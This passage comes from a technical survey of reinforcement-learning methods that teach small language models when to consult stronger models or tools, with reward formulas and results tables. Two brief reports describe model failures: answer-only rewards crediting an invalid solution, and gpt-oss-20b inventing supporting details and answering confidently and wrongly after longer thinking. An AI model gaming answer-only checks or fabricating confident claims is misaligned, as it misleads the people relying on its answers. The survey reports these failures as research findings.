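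If each request costs $\lambda$, an attempt with one request earns $q-\lambda$ on average, and asking earns more exactly when $q-p>\lambda$. This is the gain rule again. Sowietzki and colleagues train their controller with a return of this kind,

$$G=Y-\kappa N,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the task succeeds, $N$ is the number of consultations and $\kappa$ is the price of each. They note that maximising it is the Lagrangian form of maximising success under a consultation budget. A developer who has a budget but no price can therefore raise $\kappa$ until the trained model's spending fits. Router-R1, a system that Kim and colleagues compare with their own, also puts the cost of calls into its reward, while their own method aims for good performance with the overall cost kept within a budget.

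If the penalty for asking is above the largest gain, which is 0.55 in the invented workload, the model should never ask. But the model can stop asking at a much lower penalty, because $q$ depends on how well it uses the replies. Early in training it may write poor requests and ignore good advice, so that asking adds only 0.05 where it would later add 0.30. A penalty of 0.10 then makes requests rarer before the model has learned to benefit from them. Once no attempt contains a request, the model can't learn that asking would have helped.

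*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model that can consult a textbook. The model has less reason to consult the book as it gets better at solving problems alone. The remedy is a bonus for right answers that involved consulting the book, which is reduced as training proceeds.

GRPO can distort the penalty for asking because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are right and one of them included a request, with a penalty of 0.01. After the division, that attempt scores about −2.6, and it would score the same with a penalty of 0.30 because the size of the penalty cancels out. The same happens when all eight attempts are wrong. Even a tiny penalty therefore pushes strongly against asking on questions where every attempt has the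 same result. This is mostly welcome, since asking seldom helps on such questions, but the trained model may act as if the penalty were different from the one in the reward.

Some rewards charge for help only when the final answer is right. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, use one, and so does FLyBy, the system of Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, so as not to reward the model for failing cheaply. In a simple version with a charge of $\lambda$, asking earns $q(1-\lambda)$ on average, which is more than $p$ when

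$$q-p>\lambda q.$$

The effective penalty for asking is now $\lambda q$, which is close to zero when success is unlikely. With $\lambda=0.10$, the expected reward on a question beyond both models is 0.09 for asking and 0.05 for working alone. The model therefore learns to ask, even though asking raises the chance of success by only 0.05, which is less than $\lambda$. On the invented workload, this reward leads to the same choices as the low-confidence rule, including its wasted requests.

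### RelayLLM

In RelayLLM, Huang and colleagues used a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, to help Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Before the stronger model receives the unfinished solution, a program removes the weaker model's command requesting $n$ tokens, so that the stronger model sees only ordinary text. The command stays in the weaker model's own copy.

The weaker model might never write this command by chance, so reinforcement learning might have no requests to reward. Huang and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised warm-up. The weaker model solves problems alone, a program inserts commands at random places in its solutions, and the model learns to imitate the results. Each requested length is a digit from 1 to 9 multiplied by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, capped at the length of the remaining text. Because the positions and lengths are random and the text after each command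 is still the weaker model's own, this stage teaches the model how to write a valid request but not when to make one.

Before reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues have the oracle answer every training problem ten times. They keep only the problems it gets right at least five times, because the model can't learn much from asking about problems the oracle usually gets wrong.

The simple reward is

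$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]-\rho,$$

where $\rho$, the call ratio, is the share of the solution's tokens that the oracle wrote. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a request for 20 tokens costs 0.02 and a request for 300 costs 0.30. Because $\rho$ is a share, the weaker model could also lower the charge by writing a longer solution itself.

The difficulty-aware reward depends on how the whole group of eight attempts turned out:

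| Result of the group | Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt was right without a request | Right without a request | 1.5 |
| | Right with a request | $1-\rho$ |
| | Wrong | 0 |
| Only attempts with a request were right | Right with a request | $1-\rho$ |
| | No request | −1.0 |
| No attempt was right | With a request | $\rho$ |
| | No request | 0 |

The bonus of 1.5 is a strong incentive to work alone. In a group that qualifies for it, working alone earns about $1.5p$ and a short request earns about $q$, so asking earns more reward only while $p$ is below two-thirds of $q$. If help would raise the chance of success to 0.90, the model should stop asking once its chance of succeeding alone reaches 0.60, even though it gives up a 0.30 gain in its chance of success. The penalty of −1.0 encourages asking by discouraging blind guesses on problems that the model has solved only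 with help.

Huang and colleagues reward the model for asking even when no attempt is right, to encourage it to seek help when it is very uncertain. The attempt in which the oracle wrote the largest share gets the most reward. The filter limits the harm this does in training. If all eight attempts passed the whole problem to an oracle that is right half the time, all eight would fail in only one group in 256. A group with no right answer is therefore more likely to mean that the weaker model asked for too little help or used it badly. There is no such filter once the system is in use, so the model could keep asking on questions that the oracle can't answer either.

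The table shows the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens from the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone, untrained | 42.50% | – |
| Ordinary GRPO training, no oracle | 44.06% | – |
| Simple reward | 49.30% | 0.43% |
| Difficulty-aware reward | 49.52% | 1.07% |
| Same, without the filter | 48.76% | 3.30% |
| Same, with a reward of 1 instead of 1.5 | 49.34% | 4.10% |
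| Same, without the payment when all attempts fail | 47.56% | 0.65% |
| Oracle alone | 54.12% | 100% |

The difficulty-aware reward scores only 0.22 points higher than the simple one and uses about two and a half times as many oracle tokens. Its whole advantage comes from OlympiadBench, where it is 4.1 points better. The simple reward is better on three of the other five problem sets. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the difficulty-aware reward has a larger lead of 0.79 points.

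The elaborate reward does worse than the simple one without the bonus for asking when all attempts fail. The bonus for working alone can make the model ask too rarely, and the bonus for asking probably offsets this. A developer starting from scratch has little reason to use anything more complicated than the simple reward with the filter.

Huang and colleagues also trained versions that requested a fixed number of tokens each time. The version with 500-token requests reached 51.17% accuracy, with the oracle generating 5.37% of the tokens. Letting the model choose the length therefore uses fewer oracle tokens but doesn't give the highest accuracy.

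All of these rewards depend only on the final answer, so they can reward faulty reasoning. In an example that Huang and colleagues present as a success, the task is to find the sum of the squares of a list of positive integers. The list adds up to 30, its only mode is 9, and its median is an integer that isn't in the list. The weaker model requested 300 tokens from the oracle, which used them to try out possible lists. The weaker model settled on 1, 3, 8, 9 and 9, and answered 236. This solution is invalid because the list's median, 8, is in the list. The correct list is 5, 7, 9 and 9, but its squares also add up to 236, so the attempt would be marked correct.

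The skill of asking carried over to other subjects, although all the training problems were in math. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 59.0% when trained with the difficulty-aware reward and 49.8% with ordinary training. The oracle alone scored 66.5%.

Huang and colleagues then blocked the command to find out how the trained models did without the oracle. The AIME sets contain hard problems from an American competition, and the easier sets are the other four:

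| Training | Easier sets, with oracle | Easier sets, alone | AIME, with oracle | AIME, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | – | 59.51% | – | 13.18% |
| Simple reward | 66.03% | 61.12% | 15.84% | 13.13% |
| Difficulty-aware reward | 66.78% | 60.26% | 15.00% | 11.93% |

On the easier sets, both versions did slightly better alone than the baseline model, which had trained without an oracle. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weaker model learned to reason better from the oracle's text. The filter may explain part of the difference, because the baseline trained on the unfiltered problems. On AIME, the version with the difficulty-aware reward did worse alone than the baseline, so it had become somewhat dependent on help.

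Replacing the 8-billion-parameter oracle used in training with a 0.6-billion-parameter one, which is weaker than the model being helped, still gave better results than having no oracle. A 14-billion-parameter oracle did slightly worse than the original. The model being helped seems to have adapted to being interrupted and to the original oracle's style. Some of the drop in performance when the command is blocked may therefore come from the disruption and not from missing knowledge. A developer who switches to a newer oracle should test the policy again, even if the new oracle is better.

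### Credit for individual requests

When training gives a single reward for a whole attempt, it makes every request for help in a successful attempt more likely, including the useless ones. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) addresses this with a method called CARL, in which the model gets help from a search engine and a Python interpreter rather than a stronger model.

CARL divides each attempt into steps. The model calls a tool, summarises the result, and either calls another tool or answers. A second output of the same network, called the critic, reads the text so far and estimates the probability $V$ that the attempt will end with a right answer. The credit for each step is the change in this estimate:

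$$A_k=V_{k+1}-V_k,\qquad A_{\text{last}}=R-V_{\text{last}},$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the estimate starts at 0.30, rises to 0.70 after a search, and falls to 0.50 when the model's summary omits a useful detail. The model then answers correctly, for a result of 1. The search gets credit of +0.40, the summary −0.20 and the answer +0.50. These add up to 0.70, the result minus the first estimate, so CARL only changes how the credit is divided. On an easy question where the estimate starts at 0.95 and stays there after a search, the search gets no credit.

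To test whether this division matters, Kumar and colleagues instead gave each step the credit $R-V_k$, which is never negative in a successful attempt. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score on five sets of questions fell from 48.0 to 40.9.

The critic has to be fairly accurate before the main training begins. Kumar and colleagues sort questions by whether the untrained model can answer them without tools in at least one of five attempts. The model then attempts questions from both groups with and without tools, and the critic learns to predict the results by minimising the Brier score.

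The critic's first estimate separated questions the model could answer alone from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.93 at 7 billion parameters and 0.85 at 3 billion. Calibration also matters because the credit is the difference between two estimates, so a distorted scale gives credits of the wrong size. The calibration error was 0.043 after full preparation, 0.137 when the critic prepared on randomly chosen data, and 0.238 with no preparation. On HotpotQA, CARL's lead over Search-R1, an earlier method that trains a model to search, shrank from 5.1 points with full preparation to 1.7 with none. Even with preparation, the critic still misjudged many single steps. For example, its estimate rose after only 79.4% of successful summaries.

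The table compares the trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of factual questions:

| Method | Tool use on questions it can't answer alone | Tool use on questions it can | Accuracy on questions it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 95.4% | 82.6% | 77.2% |
| CARL | 97.8% | 38.6% | 87.0% |

CARL's reward doesn't penalize tool use, so by the incentive argument the model should learn to use tools wherever they help at all. It probably learned restraint because searching often made its answers worse. When an untrained model had to search on every question, it was right on only 72.4% of the questions it could sometimes answer alone. Consulting a strong oracle would make answers to easy questions worse less often, so a developer who applied CARL to paid consultations would probably still need to add a penalty for each one.

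On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the quality of the helper mattered more than the training method. CARL raised accuracy from 22.1% to 30.4%, and replacing its basic search engine with a commercial one raised it to 45.0%.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the critic's first estimate could also determine when to send a question to a larger model. Used alone, the estimate would have the same weakness as the low-confidence rule.

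### Learning to express doubt through teamwork

A model can also learn to signal doubt because its partners need to know whether to trust it. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) train three copies of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to answer factual questions together. One copy receives the question and can ask the other two, one of which can search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of medical research. The helpers have different tools but are no more capable than the model that asks them.

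Each helper can search first or reply from memory, and it marks its reply as an answer or a hedge. When asked where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from, for example, one helper searched and answered "Forges de Pompey", while the other hedged that it came from Australia. The asker relayed the confident answer, which was right. Before training, the asker already preferred the confident reply in 80% of such cases.

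All three copies receive the same reward, the quality of the final answer minus a small penalty $\delta$ for each search. If a helper marks a bad guess as an answer, the asker may choose it, which lowers the reward for all three.

Eisenstein and colleagues analyse a simplified game to find out when this works. Two helpers succeed with probabilities $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ if they search and $\beta$ if they guess. The asker trusts a helper that searched over one that guessed, and otherwise picks at random. In this game, each helper pays for its own search. If the second helper guesses, the first earns $\alpha_1-\delta$ by searching and $\beta$ by guessing, so it should search when

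$$\alpha_1-\beta>\delta,$$

which is the gain rule once more. Suppose $\alpha_1=0.8$, $\alpha_2=0.2$, $\beta=0.3$ and $\delta=0.05$. The first helper should search. The second should then guess and hedge, because searching would reduce its reward from 0.80 to 0.45 by making the asker choose at random between the two.

When both search tools are good and about equally accurate, the game has two stable outcomes. Either helper may end up searching, so a confident reply doesn't reliably come from the better source. The training therefore works best when the helpers' tools suit clearly different questions.

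For each training question, the three copies play 32 rounds. The program groups the rounds by their sequence of actions, finds the sequence with the highest average reward and trains the model on the best round with that sequence. Averaging makes a lucky guess less likely to become a training example.

Eisenstein and colleagues then tested the model alone, with one search tool at a time. The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, where 1 is a perfect match:

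| Search tool and questions | Searches, untrained | Score, untrained | Searches, trained | Score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, medical questions | 98.4% | 0.577 | 22.8% | 0.568 |
| PubMed, general questions | 97.7% | 0.112 | 19.1% | 0.235 |
| Wikipedia, general questions | 99.5% | 0.338 | 48.0% | 0.321 |
| Wikipedia, unfamiliar question set | 99.4% | 0.521 | 36.2% | 0.434 |

On the kinds of questions used in training, the model searched far less with little or no loss in score. On the unfamiliar set, which has many questions about little-known people and places, it searched too rarely and its score fell by 0.087. A second method trained the model directly to answer when right and hedge when wrong. With this method, the model searched on only 13.1% of the unfamiliar questions and scored 0.373. On familiar questions, its doubt matched its errors slightly better than with the first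 method.

In the most informative test, the game was the same except that the asker knew which helper had sent each reply. The asker could then learn to trust the PubMed helper on medical questions without relying on its expressed confidence. The helpers therefore had less reason to hedge honestly, and their hedges predicted their errors much less well. This is good evidence that the calibration came from the incentive, and not just from extra training on factual questions.

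### Choosing among models and tools

Su and colleagues' ToolOrchestra trains a small model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, to call both other models and ordinary tools. The other models include stronger ones such as GPT-5 and specialised ones for mathematics and programming, and the tools include web search and a code interpreter. The small model decides what to do next after each reply, for up to 50 turns.

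Without training, models choose their helpers badly. When choosing which model to call, Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, while GPT-5 mostly called GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of itself. Giving GPT-5 access to other models lowered its score from 35.1% to 21.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

The ToolOrchestra reward for a successful attempt combines correctness, monetary cost, time and use of the user's preferred tools, weighted by the user's preferences. Su and colleagues first rescale each part so that the lowest value in a group of attempts becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this removes the absolute size of the cost, so a difference of one cent between attempts can count as much as a difference of one dollar.

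They also varied the available helpers and their prices from one training example to the next. The aim was to teach the model to respond to prices and not to memorise a favourite helper. These are the results:

| Coordinating model | Available helpers | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES (factual research) | τ²-Bench (tool use) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Tools only | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents |
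| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Tools and models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Tools and models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |

The costs are averages over the first two sets. The two Qwen rows best show the effect of training, because both models had the same helpers. Training raised all three scores by about 7 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. When Su and colleagues replaced the helpers with models that had not appeared in training, the trained model still had the best scores among the coordinators they tested. It read a short description of each new model's strengths and weaknesses before choosing.

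### Help that ends with training

A stronger model can also help during training only, so that the finished model works alone, without consultation fees. *EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems while letting it consult a stronger model, QwQ-32B. The weaker model can send up to three questions at a time to copies of QwQ-32B.

At training step $s$, the expert's reply reaches the weaker model with probability $1/s$, so it always arrives at step 1 but only one time in ten at step 10. If a reply would raise the chance of success from $p$ to $q$, the expected gain from asking is $(q-p)/s$. The gain from asking therefore shrinks as training goes on, even though the reward includes no explicit penalty for asking. The model asked often at first and much less later, while its accuracy remained stable.

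On three sets of competition problems, the finished model was right 64.07% of the time on average without any help. The same model reached 59.16% with reinforcement learning alone and 42.53% before training. The timing of the help made a large difference:

| Chance that a reply arrives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Constant 2% (same total amount of help) | 59.65% |
| $1/s^2$ (fades faster) | 59.76% |
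| $1/\sqrt{s}$ (fades more slowly) | 62.82% |
| $1/s$ | 64.07% |

Help is most useful early in training, when the weaker model rarely finds a right answer by itself and so has little to learn from. If the help ends too soon, most of the benefit disappears. The experts must also have different knowledge from the weaker model. When they were copies of it, the result was 58.85%, no better than training without help.

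Simply removing the oracle after ordinary reward training can leave a model that depends on it. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, measured this on long tasks such as programming, online shopping and building websites. The weaker model was Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, and it could send questions in its own words to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table gives average scores with and without the adviser:

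| Training | With adviser | Without adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 45.3 | 9.8 |
| Task reward only | 62.4 | 47.5 | 14.9 |
| Task reward and distillation | 61.4 | 59.8 | 1.6 |

When trained only on the task reward, the model became good at using advice but barely improved at working alone. Distillation, or training the model to do by itself what it previously did with advice, closed most of the gap between its performance with advice and its performance alone.

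For the distillation, Luo and colleagues keep the records of successful attempts in which the model consulted the adviser. The model then tries the same task again without help. For each token $y$ that it writes, a program computes two probabilities with the same model. One, $p(y)$, is the probability in the ordinary situation, and the other, $q(y)$, is the probability when the successful record is added to the input. The training signal is

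$$\log q(y)-\log p(y),$$

with very large values cut off. If a token has a probability of 0.20 normally and 0.60 with the record, the signal is about +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. The method needs only the adviser's text, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities.

*SynAct* (2026) transfers the help more explicitly. During training, a strong model examines a limited number of decisions that seem to have mattered most and writes a reusable rule. The weaker agent later applies the rule without the strong model when it encounters the same kind of error.

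Withdrawing the oracle after training makes sense when the tasks in use resemble those in training and there are enough of them to justify the cost of training. But training doesn't transfer all of the oracle's knowledge to the weaker model. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the oracle alone scored 80.7, about 21 points more than the distilled model alone. Restoring access to the oracle added only 1.6 points, so the questions the distilled model had learned to ask closed little of the gap.

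## Thinking longer or asking for missing knowledge

A weaker model that is unsure can also keep reasoning, which uses only its own tokens. Lee and colleagues, who built FLyBy, studied when further reasoning is enough. In one of their examples, a 4-billion-parameter model had to choose the next step for a patient with a mechanical heart valve whose red blood cells were breaking down. It narrowed the problem to the cause of the breakdown, but none of eight continuations from this point reached the right answer. The model then asked an oracle what causes this kind of anaemia, and the oracle replied that a leak around the valve is a common cause. With that reply, seven of eight continuations reached the right answer, an ultrasound scan through the oesophagus, although the reply hadn't mentioned it.

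### Two kinds of failure

A reasoning state $s$ is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. To estimate its value, Lee and colleagues let the model continue from it $N$ times and count how many of the final answers $a_n$ match the correct answer $y^*$:

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_n=y^*].$$

A model faces an execution bottleneck when it can reach the answer by its own reasoning but doesn't do so reliably. It faces a knowledge bottleneck when it lacks knowledge that more reasoning can't reliably supply. In practice, a state counts as an execution bottleneck if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, and as a knowledge bottleneck if none does.

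The boundary therefore depends on how many continuations are sampled. If 10% of possible continuations from a state succeed, the chance of seeing no success is 43% with eight samples and 0.1% with 64. Lee and colleagues drew more samples from 76 states that had no success in the first eight, and 28 of them had at least one by the 64th. In those 28 states, relevant information still helped far more than a prompt to reconsider, so the label has some practical meaning even where it is literally wrong.

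The label alone doesn't determine whether the model should ask, though. In another of their examples, the model calculated the wind force on an antenna and got an implausibly small result. Two of eight continuations succeeded, which makes this an execution bottleneck. After the model asked for the correct drag formula, all eight succeeded. The gain rule handles this case if $p$ is the chance of success after further thinking and the rule also counts the cost of that thinking. Measuring $V$ takes many long continuations and a known answer, so a deployed model can't do it, but a developer can use $V$ to study models and build training data.

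### What hesitation words achieve

Lee and colleagues tested whether small models fail because they don't notice their own uncertainty. They used five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) and three Gemma 4 models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They kept problems that a model solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts, and found about 13,400 places where the model had written one of nine hesitation words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might" or "check". From each place, they generated eight continuations that kept the word and eight that started just before it with all nine words banned. A second experiment, which supplied hints, brought the total to 272,000 continuations.

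Small models often wrote hesitation words, but these words raised their chance of success much less than for large models. The words helped mainly in execution bottlenecks. They also made the final answers less varied, so reconsidering mostly makes the model settle on a solution it could already reach.

The word list comes from *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* by Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), who are more positive about doubt. They cut off failed solutions partway, inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. This recovered around 15% of the failures, even though the model wasn't told what was wrong. These were base models, which almost never correct themselves unprompted, so a reminder may have helped them more than it would help the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied.

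Reasoning models question their work unprompted, but often when nothing is wrong. Kim, Luo and colleagues examined corrections that followed a doubt without any visible error. On average, only 24.4% of these came in a solution that was actually going wrong. The share was 20.5% for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters and 15.8% with 14 billion. The larger model could have a lower share without being worse at judging itself, because it is right more often and so more of its doubts fall on correct work.

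*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) analyzed more than a million reasoning records and found that models rarely changed approach spontaneously, and that these changes seldom improved accuracy. Triggering a change from outside when the model's token probabilities showed high uncertainty did improve accuracy. A developer who wants the model to reconsider should therefore use a confidence signal to decide when to trigger a change, rather than rely on spontaneous ones.

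Hesitation words can also signal when to bring in a stronger model. *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the stronger model write the next step when three reasoning steps in a row contain such words. The trigger fired in only 4.7% of steps, but it raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 23.3% to 29.6%. The comparison was with no trigger, not with handing over the same number of steps at random, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using hesitation words to choose the steps.

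A lack of hesitation isn't good evidence that a solution is right, either. Among 93 solutions with clear mistakes, Zhao, Peng and colleagues found that 88 contained a step in which more than 85% of the tokens had a probability above about 95%. They use such steps as a second trigger. But 38% of all steps met this condition, so almost any long solution would contain one, whether it was right or wrong.

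### What more thinking can and can't recover

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give a theoretical reason why reflection can't fill every gap. Let $A$ be the right answer to a question $c$, $M$ the trained model and $R$ its final answer. The text that the model writes while thinking depends on $A$ only through what training has stored in $M$, so

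$$I(A;R\mid c)\le I(A;M\mid c),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the question is on what day of the year an obscure person was born, and the training data contained nothing about it. All 365 dates are equally likely as far as the model is concerned, and no amount of thinking will do better than one in 365.

In tests of 14 reasoning models answering factual questions without a search tool, longer thinking didn't consistently raise accuracy for most of them. The accuracy of o4-mini barely changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. Longer thinking can even do harm by leading a model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. When gpt-oss-20b thought longer about SimpleQA questions, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously left unanswered. In one case, it invented supporting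 details and went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. This is a problem for any consultation policy that relies on the model's confidence after thinking.

On a set of hard research questions, longer thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when the model had a search tool. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

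The bound has a gap, however, because a model may have stored a fact that it can't readily recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact from Wikipedia as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article. They then reworded the question about the fact and also asked it in the reverse direction. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

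Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, so it often makes sense for them to think before asking. Small models more often lack the fact. In the Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters had not stored and could not work out 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion.

Some thinking is usually better than none, even on factual questions. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asked 34 models for complete lists of facts, such as every song that met certain conditions. Turning on thinking improved factual accuracy for every model that offered it. All the models also improved greatly when given the Wikipedia page with the answer, which suggests that recall was the main obstacle.

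A model may also think for too long. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that repeatedly prompting a model to "wait" and keep thinking raises accuracy at first and then lowers it. Spending the same number of tokens on several separate attempts and taking a majority vote worked better. Voting can help with an execution bottleneck, but not if none of the attempts finds the answer.

### Larger models make better use of the same help

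In their second experiment, Lee and colleagues interrupted failed solutions at four points and added either a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check," a hint from a much stronger model, or a hint written for a different problem. The stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had solved the problem first and was told not to reveal the answer. They included the mismatched hint to check whether any additional text would help.

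In knowledge bottlenecks, the unrelated hint did little, the prompt to reconsider helped modestly, and the relevant hint helped far more. These bottlenecks were also much more common in science than in mathematics, which is consistent with the model often lacking a fact. But the hint for mathematical problems usually described the key strategy, so the experiment doesn't distinguish missing facts from a missing plan.

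The benefit of a relevant hint generally grew with model size. The measured benefit dropped for the largest Qwen and Gemma models only because the problems they still failed on were harder. On problems shared with the next smaller model, the benefit kept rising. The models that most need help are therefore the least able to use it, and a developer can't assume that a good reply will be enough for a very small model to solve a problem.

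*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* supports this on school mathematics, although the result depends on how one measures the benefit. Three Llama models received the first 90% of an answer by a 70-billion-parameter model, which was right 98.0% of the time when working alone:

| Size of the weaker model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the hint | Gain in points | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
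| 1 billion | 42.8% | 76.0% | 33.2 | 60% |
| 3 billion | 77.5% | 94.1% | 16.6 | 81% |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 95.2% | 10.4 | 79% |

The smallest model still gained the most points from this kind of hint. But even when given nearly the whole answer, it did slightly worse than the 3-billion-parameter model did alone.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They gave models of many sizes progressively larger parts of a worked solution. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as the hint grew, and larger models were generally more accurate than smaller ones at every hint level. At a given accuracy, a longer hint could substitute for a larger model at a roughly constant rate, so a hint moves a model along much the same curve as an increase in size.

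Suppose a model's accuracy follows a standard S-curve, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and a hint adds 2 to $z$ for every model. Accuracy then rises from 2% to 13% for a weak model, from 20% to 65% for a middling one, and from 80% to 97% for a strong one. The middling model gains the most percentage points, but the share of errors removed rises with starting accuracy, from 11% to 56% to 84%. A very weak model may therefore gain little from help simply because it starts so low on the curve, even if it is no worse at using advice. The cause makes little difference to a consultation policy, because the gain from asking is small either way.

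### How FLyBy learns to ask

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to ask for missing knowledge in the middle of their reasoning. With each request, the model also chooses one of three depths:

| Depth | Oracle | Longest reply | Price per million output tokens | Fee for 1,000 replies of full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 128 tokens | $0.188 | $0.02 |
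| 2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 512 tokens | $0.400 | $0.20 |
| 3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,536 tokens | $0.870 | $1.34 |

The oracle receives only a short question, not the original problem, and is instructed to supply facts, formulas or concepts without solving anything. A filter rejects requests that copy too much of the problem's wording.

The first stage of training teaches the model how to ask. Lee and colleagues picked places in failed attempts at 800 problems where the model had expressed doubt, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a suitable question for each. They then ran four continuations without the reply and four with it, and kept only the 95 examples where all four without the reply failed and at least three with it succeeded.

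A model trained only on these complete solutions rarely asked, because the request made up only a tiny part of each one. Adding examples that contained only the request made the model ask more often, but it kept asking after it had received a reply. A third kind of example, which covered only the first 128 tokens after a reply, was meant to teach it to go back to reasoning. The final set had 475 examples, including ordinary solutions without requests.

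The second stage is reinforcement learning on new problems, with the reward

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]\,(1-\lambda\hat C).$$

Here $\hat C$ is the attempt's total cost, including the weaker model's own computing time, rescaled so that the cheapest of eight attempts at the same problem has 0 and the dearest has 1. If asking has a rescaled cost of $\hat C_a$ and working alone one of $\hat C_w$, asking earns more on average when

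$$q(1-\lambda\hat C_a)>p(1-\lambda\hat C_w).$$

When asking carries the largest penalty and working alone the smallest, this becomes $q-p>\lambda q$. This is the condition derived earlier for rewards that penalize a request only when the answer is correct, so FLyBy's reward also does little to discourage requests on questions the model would probably get wrong even with help. Lee and colleagues set $\lambda=0.1$ for the main system.

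The reverse can also happen, because a short reply may save a long derivation. If asking has the lowest cost of the options and working alone the highest, the condition becomes $q>p(1-\lambda)$. With $p=0.50$, the reward favours asking whenever $q$ is above 0.45, even when the model would succeed less often by asking.

The penalty mainly affected which depth the model chose. At $\lambda=0.05$, it shifted towards oracles with larger penalties, while at 0.1 and 0.2 it mostly used the one with the smallest. At 0.2, training sometimes discouraged correct attempts because it compares each reward with the group's average. If seven of eight attempts are right, a correct attempt whose penalty lowers its reward to 0.8 can fall below that average. At 0.1, this can happen only when all eight are right. In all three versions, the model learned to make several requests per problem, although the 95 rescue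 examples contained only one each.

### What asking added

The test set consisted of 1,158 hard problems in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model had solved each one no more than 4 times in 16 attempts. The main measure is pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right.

| System | Pass@8 | Pass@1 | Cost of 1,000 attempts |
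|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.17% | 4.84% | $1.33 |
| Qwen3-4B, told about the tool but untrained | 24.36% | 6.87% | $0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, one request before reasoning | 34.06% | 14.02% | $1.07 |
| FLyBy-4B, first stage only | 36.39% | 10.96% | $0.89 |
| FLyBy-4B | 45.96% | 16.85% | $0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.64% | 22.03% | $2.54 |
| FLyBy-8B | 51.81% | 22.19% | $1.84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 56.89% | 43.64% | $6.26 |

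FLyBy-4B more than doubled the untrained model's pass@8 and beat the 14-billion-parameter model at about a third of the cost. But pass@8 counts a problem as solved if any of the eight answers is right, and a user who can't check the answers won't know which one to trust. FLyBy-4B closed 69% of the gap between the untrained model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by pass@8 but only 31% by pass@1, where the 14-billion-parameter model was clearly better.

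Even so, FLyBy-4B was good value. A system that sent problems to DeepSeek-V4-Pro at random would have to send 31% of them to reach the same pass@1, and would spend about $2.86 per 1,000 attempts, three times what FLyBy-4B cost. FLyBy-4B was also cheaper than the untrained model working alone, probably because the replies replaced long stretches of reasoning.

The most informative comparison is with making a single request before reasoning, because that method needs no training. Using the cheapest oracle, it achieved more than half of FLyBy-4B's improvement in pass@8 and about three-quarters of its improvement in pass@1. FLyBy's lead was larger on harder problems. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model working out what it lacks before it asks. That seems plausible, but FLyBy could also ask several times and use stronger oracles, which may also explain the difference.

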